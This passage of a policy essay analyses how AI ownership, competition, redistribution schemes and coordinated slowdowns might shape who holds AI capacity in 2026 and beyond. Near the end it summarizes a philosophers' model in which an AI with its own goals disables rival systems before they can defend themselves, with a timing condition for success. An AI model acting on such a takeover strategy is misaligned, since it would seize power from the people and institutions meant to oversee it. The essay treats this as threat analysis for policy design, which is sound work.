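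Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November. That sale and a private placement were expected to raise more than $80 billion, which gave the company a commercial reason to look trustworthy. It might have welcomed evaluators anyway, and the timing is consistent with either motive or both.

The companies are so alike that their similar conduct is weak evidence that pressure would make all owners behave alike. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the leading developers are American, and they rent from or sell to one another. They resemble the closely related bacterial populations that usually evolve in similar ways. A state that directs AI for its own ends, or a family that inherits a tenth of the world's data centres, might behave differently under the same pressure, but there is no example of either in 2026.

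### What record of decisions would help

Suppose that cautious owners halt work after 60 per cent of serious warnings and other owners after 30 per cent. Even with a difference this large, an observer would need about 40 comparable warnings for each kind of owner to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. The public knows of only a handful from 2026, and they are not comparable.

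A useful record would include the warnings after which a company carried on, as well as those after which it paused. For each warning, it would describe what the company knew at the time, how far ahead or behind it was, what it stood to lose by delaying, and what its rivals were doing. Companies often announce pauses but usually don't announce that they ignored a warning, so a list of public pauses makes companies look more cautious than they are.

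In the most informative cases, only one thing would change. If a company became more cautious as soon as a rule bound all its rivals, competitive pressure had probably been holding it back. If it changed course under a new chief executive while its rivals and its lead stayed the same, the owner's values probably mattered. Anthropic's policy suggests another such test. If the company gained a clear lead and still didn't adopt the stronger safeguards, competition would no longer explain their absence. Its lead in revenue isn't enough for this test, because the policy concerns a lead in AI development, and its models' lead in June was within the margin of error.

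Part of this record has begun to appear. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it continues to develop and deploy its models. Williams and Freund point out that it could say in a report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and that it is going ahead anyway. Such a statement would be unusually direct evidence of an owner acting against its own preference. But Anthropic writes the reports, decides what to leave out, and needs an outside review only in narrow circumstances, although METR's freedom to publish may make omissions harder. When Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed as systematically. If five companies published reports this often, each covering one comparable decision, collecting the 80 decisions needed would take four to eight years.

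## Changing who holds AI or changing how holders compete

Legislators and companies are already choosing measures, years before anyone could collect 80 comparable decisions. Some measures would change who holds AI capacity or who receives the income from it, while others would change the terms on which the holders compete. In December 2026 most were only proposals, and several of the rest were promises that a company could withdraw.

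### Spreading ownership and income

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare ways of sharing the income from AI once it can do every essential task. They assume that AI serves human aims, as the ten-owner case does. Software can be copied onto whatever hardware is available, so chips, robots and other hardware become the limit on output. In their model, the hardware owners' share of all income rises towards 100 per cent.

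In that case, only measures that change who owns hardware or who receives the income from it reduce inequality for long. Growiec and colleagues find that universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal claim on the income from capital, would do so, as would a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises as capital grows. They do not say how much inequality is acceptable.

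Other taxes work less well. A tax on each unit of text a model processes would raise a shrinking share of income, because software stops being scarce. A consumption tax could help during the transition, but it fails if machines use much of the output for purposes other than human consumption. Among the ten owners, a keeper who puts everything into new machines would pay almost no consumption tax, while a giver's gifts would be taxed as soon as the public spent them.

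A basic income has to grow with the economy. If it starts at 20 per cent of average income and never rises while the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, after 30 years it is worth little more than 1 per cent of average income. Basic capital avoids this problem because its income grows with the capital. But people must not be able to sell their claims, or a few buyers could end up with most of them, much as lottery winners in Georgia soon sold their plots.

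For the first position, a claim on income doesn't make anyone an owner, because somebody else may still instruct the machines. If the public holds a tenth of a company's shares, it keeps that tenth however much the company reinvests, as long as the company issues no new shares. But the public receives nothing until the company pays dividends, and the voting shareholders choose the people who decide whether to pay them. A public fund therefore changes the starting allocation if it has votes, but otherwise changes only what owners must share.

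A company could also bind itself with a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. For example, if it promised half of any profit above 1 per cent of world output and later earned 3 per cent, it would give away 1 per cent of world output. Such a promise is easier to obtain early, while profits that large look remote and the promise costs little. The company's later leaders may want to escape it, so outsiders need to be able to enforce it in court.

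Existing company control structures include the public benefit corporation, Anthropic's legal form, which lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. This gives generous directors room to act but doesn't ensure that their successors will be generous. Much depends on who appoints the directors, especially after a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

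Other measures aim to stop a small group from seizing power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. They also think some power-sharing agreements are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up. Obedient machines, unlike soldiers and officials, never refuse an order, so another measure is to build AI that won't help anyone take power illegally, even though this makes it less obedient.

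Rules for dividing new resources would matter most if defence dominance made the first division permanent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, but lawyers still dispute what a company may own there. Rules are easier to agree on before anyone holds resources that the rules would take away. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing the legal framework now.

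### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace at which AI research becomes automated. None of them promised to slow down. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The fearful owner in the two-owner example is in the same position.

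Amodei's September essay went further. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed evaluators working inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could not take either of the last two steps alone.

In his November sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes the risks of AI both to the choices of the people who build it and to those of the societies that govern it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the five principles that he wants lawmakers to adopt:

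- Companies would assess risks when they start to train or internally use a new frontier model, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would get access close to that of employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
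- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capability.

Anthropic is testing a much shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making the next generation more capable. A leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose its lead before the wait ended. That risk is a reason to want a law, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept the full wait if it had no rivals.

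The company also postponed pretraining, the costly first stage of building a model, for its next system. It moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

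The White House accord covers more companies but commits them to less. Its six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These controls are meant to catch models that act in unexpected ways, and would do little about a model that faithfully helps its owner take power.

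An agreement between countries needs a way to detect cheating. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outside observer can't easily tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' queries. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews checks that one country could make alone and others that need its rival's cooperation, and explains why a slowdown by one side would fail.

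Others think one country could start alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow the American ones. They learn from American models partly by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait that much longer to learn from them. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate without an agreement and keep its lead, although limits on computing power would reduce that lead. The estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from following, which outsiders can only infer.

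In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also suggest starting with American rules and extending them abroad later. Their more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would change both who holds AI and how holders compete. As Growiec and colleagues describe it, countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones, cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits for that production, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The cap would limit the race and the dividend would spread its proceeds, but the richest owners could still buy most of the permits.

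### The race for the first share

The starting allocation is the result of a race, and believing it is decisive makes the race worse. Suppose ten owners compete for a prize worth 100, and each receives a share in proportion to what it spends. If each spends 1, each gets 10 and is 9 better off. But one owner could then spend 21 while the others still spend 1, take 70 and be 49 better off. Spending settles only when each owner spends 9. Each then still gets 10 but is only 1 better off, and together they have spent 90 to win 100.

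How much the owners spend depends on how much they think the first shares matter. If they all expected half of the prize to be divided equally later, whatever the first shares were, they would compete for only the other 50, and each would spend 4.5. Someone who then persuaded the ten owners that the starting allocation settles everything would double their spending, even if she only wanted them to take its fairness seriously.

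Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In his model, AI replaces all human workers at some uncertain date. The wages that workers used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI labour, and each household's share of that labour depends on its wealth on the day AI arrives:

$$\text{household's AI labour} = \frac{(k/K)^{\lambda}}{\text{average of }(k/K)^{\lambda}\text{ over all households}}$$

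Here k is the household's wealth in capital, K is the average, and λ measures how strongly a household's permanent share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount of AI labour. At λ = 1 a household that is 10 per cent richer gets 10 per cent more, and at λ = 2 it gets 21 per cent more.

Saving therefore brings two rewards, the ordinary return on capital and a larger claim on future AI labour. The second reward is larger when AI is more likely to arrive next year, when λ is higher, and when AI labour will earn more. Because only capital counts towards the claim, someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up the chance of a larger share and demands a higher interest rate in return.

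Maresca took the likely arrival dates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. The table shows his results for the first year.

| Arrival dates from | How wealth counts | One-year interest rate | Thirty-year interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
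| Metaculus | In proportion (λ = 1) | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Raising λ to 4 adds only one to two points to the one-year rate, so most of the effect is already present when shares are proportional to wealth. Households begin by saving about 80 per cent of output. Because they all start equal and save equally, AI labour is divided as it would be if they had agreed not to compete, but everyone consumes less.

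Maresca calls the predicted savings rates extreme and expects real people to respond less. His model also assumes that every household believes the forecasts, that the amount of AI labour is fixed, and that wealth at a single moment decides each share permanently. Because all households are identical, the model can't show whether the rich would pull further ahead. It does show that competitive pressure can be severe without selection, purely because people expect the first shares to last.

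A desire to use power well doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", setting an example of responsible practice for others to copy. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company is also racing to build superintelligence, which induces others to do the same. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can set a good example from second place.

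Promises to share the winnings affect the race as well as its result. If all ten owners had to give half of the prize to the public, they would compete for 50 instead of 100 and spend half as much. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that shares in a rival's success likewise has less reason to fear it. The promises have to be credible before the race begins, since a winner has little reason to make them afterwards.

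A change in the allocation can also end the competition. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model an AI that tries to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. It succeeds if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

where the lag is how far the rival is behind. They have in mind AI systems with goals of their own, but the same timing would apply to an owner who ordered an attack. Suppose that an attack takes 40 days to prepare, a defence takes 10, and the rival is 45 days behind. The leader wins, because 40 is less than 55. If the lag falls to 20 days, the rival is ready in time. A waiting period that applied only to models advancing the frontier could shorten the lag in this way, and so make a takeover by one owner less likely.

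The winner of such a contest would have no rivals left to fear, so a giver could give freely and a keeper could keep everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several survivors, because a large population of AI systems is more likely than a single winner to include some that share humanity's values. They concede that persistent conflict among the survivors could make a single winner safer.

One owner could also become dominant without attacking anyone. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. Rivals caught up through imitation and investment in some simulations, but in others the leader earned more from using AI, spent the proceeds on hardware and kept pulling away, even when AI did not speed up its own improvement. A follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small. Sytsma assumes that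 AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely, so the results fit the ten-owner case better than they fit the companies of 2026.

### Which lever pays in which case

Whether to change who holds AI or how holders compete depends on whether selection is strong and whether owners' values last. The next table starts with the six givers and shows the givers' share of all capacity after 100 years in each of the four cases, leaving luck aside. The keepers' holdings grow 0.1 per cent a year faster than the givers' under weak selection and 5 per cent faster under strong selection. Where values change, they change at the simple model's rate of 2 per cent a year, and 40 per cent of the newcomers are givers.

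| Case | No help | An extra tenth at the start | Keepers' edge removed | Half of newcomers are givers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak selection, lasting values | 57.6% | 67.9% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| Weak selection, changing values | 41.6% | 42.9% | 42.7% | 50.3% |
| Strong selection, lasting values | 1.1% | 1.7% | 60.0% | 1.1% |
| Strong selection, changing values | 13.4% | 13.6% | 42.7% | 17.3% |

If selection is weak and values last, the first owners matter most. Spreading ownership, choosing who controls a company and making deals early would all be worthwhile. Rules on competition can still help, because the givers might hold 58 per cent of capacity but be too frightened to give.

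If selection is weak and values change, the effect of an extra tenth at the start has mostly faded after a century, so influencing who comes next is more effective. Ways to do that include appointing a company's directors, choosing heirs and keeping a public fund under voters' control. A giver can also try to make her own values last, which would move her capacity into the first case. The AI-enforced constitution would do this, but it would work equally well for a keeper.

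If selection is strong and values last, how holders compete matters far more than who holds AI first. The givers almost disappear unless someone removes the keepers' advantage, and starting with an extra tenth of the AI barely helps them. The exception is a transfer that gives the givers enough power to change how holders compete or to end the competition.

When selection is strong and values change, the terms of competition again matter most. Removing the edge adds 29 points, while better successors add about four. Without help, the givers do better than they would if values lasted, because new givers keep replacing those who lose ground.

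Some measures work in several cases. If a rule made every owner give a third of its output, the public would receive a third in all four cases, as long as the rule held. A public fund that owned a tenth of each of the ten owners would be almost as robust, because it would hold a tenth of the total however luck or selection shifted shares among them. Both measures would have to cover foreign companies and states, and would still depend on lawmakers who wanted to keep them.

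Nobody yet knows which case applies to AI. That also makes measures that provide more time, such as a waiting period, useful, but only if people use the time to find out and act. Otherwise these measures only postpone whichever outcome was already likely.

### Who must agree, and what they can undo

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who would have to agree | How easily people could undo it |
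|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income from capital taxes | No country has a permanent basic income | One legislature, and others if capital moves abroad | A later legislature could repeal it |
| Universal basic capital | Proposed | The same, against opposition from shareholders | Harder, because people would already hold the claims |
| Windfall clause | Proposed | The company | It depends on who can enforce the contract |
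| Evaluators and auditors | METR has begun at Anthropic, and six companies have promised auditors | Each company | Companies could withdraw access |
| Legal waiting period | Proposed, with a 14-day trial at Anthropic | One legislature at first | A later legislature could repeal it |
| International cap on robots and computing | Proposed | Every country with a large capacity | Easily, if one large country left |
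| Rules for dividing space | A treaty covers claims by states | Spacefaring countries | Hardly at all once owners can defend their claims |

Making a measure easy to undo limits the harm if it is a mistake, but also the benefit if it is right. A waiting period can end after a year with little lasting damage, but it can also end because the company that most resents it has won an election campaign's support. A bad division of the stars, however, might last as long as a good one. Sytsma's result about early action makes it harder to choose between reversible and lasting measures, because measures work best while people know least about whether they need them.

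Whether capital can move abroad also affects who has to agree to a public fund. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company that moved its headquarters abroad would still pay. A single large market could then create a fund on its own, but the fund would give nothing to people in countries where the AI companies sell little.

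The levers also differ in how far they set one group's values against another's. When a tenth of capacity moves from a keeper to a giver, the keeper loses exactly what the giver gains, so he will resist for as long as he can. Slowing down can help both, as when the two immortal owners each move from 1 point to 3 by being cautious together. People with very different worries can also support slowing down. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of Americans, including majorities of each party's supporters, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

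The details of a rule can still favour one side. A ban on reinvesting more than a fixed share of output would help givers, and a high cost of complying would help companies that are already rich. Amodei would apply his principles only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares smaller rivals, but someone would still have to decide which companies those are.

Wealth could make agreement easier. Assadi cites an argument that richer people have more to lose from conflict and less use for what they could win. Suppose an owner values wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling brings the same satisfaction, and that a fight would either double her wealth or leave her with 1 unit. With 10 units, she needs a 77 per cent chance of winning before a fight is worthwhile. With 1,000 units, she needs 91 per cent. But Assadi warns that the argument depends on how people today happen to value wealth.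 Greater wealth wouldn't restrain an owner who values each new machine as much as the last.

Assadi is also cautious about trying to stop competition. He measures the problem's tractability by how much the best effort people can reasonably make would lower the risk, compared with nobody acting. If competition had a 40 per cent chance of ruining the future and the best effort would lower that to 39, the problem would be grave but hardly tractable. He expects tractability to be lower than for more acute risks because competition may leave little room for deliberate choice.

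Attempts to stop competition could also make other dangers worse. A world government that became a tyranny could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation could even help it survive, since a regime that forbids all change doesn't have to work out which changes threaten it. Assadi therefore thinks coordination among several powers may be more promising than a single government.

The same danger applies on a smaller scale to a regulator that can stop any company from training a model. It would need inspectors in every large data centre, and anyone who captured it could halt rivals and exempt friends. Who controls the regulator would then matter as much as who first owned the machines. Dividing the inspectors among several countries would make capture harder but also give each country a way to obstruct the others.
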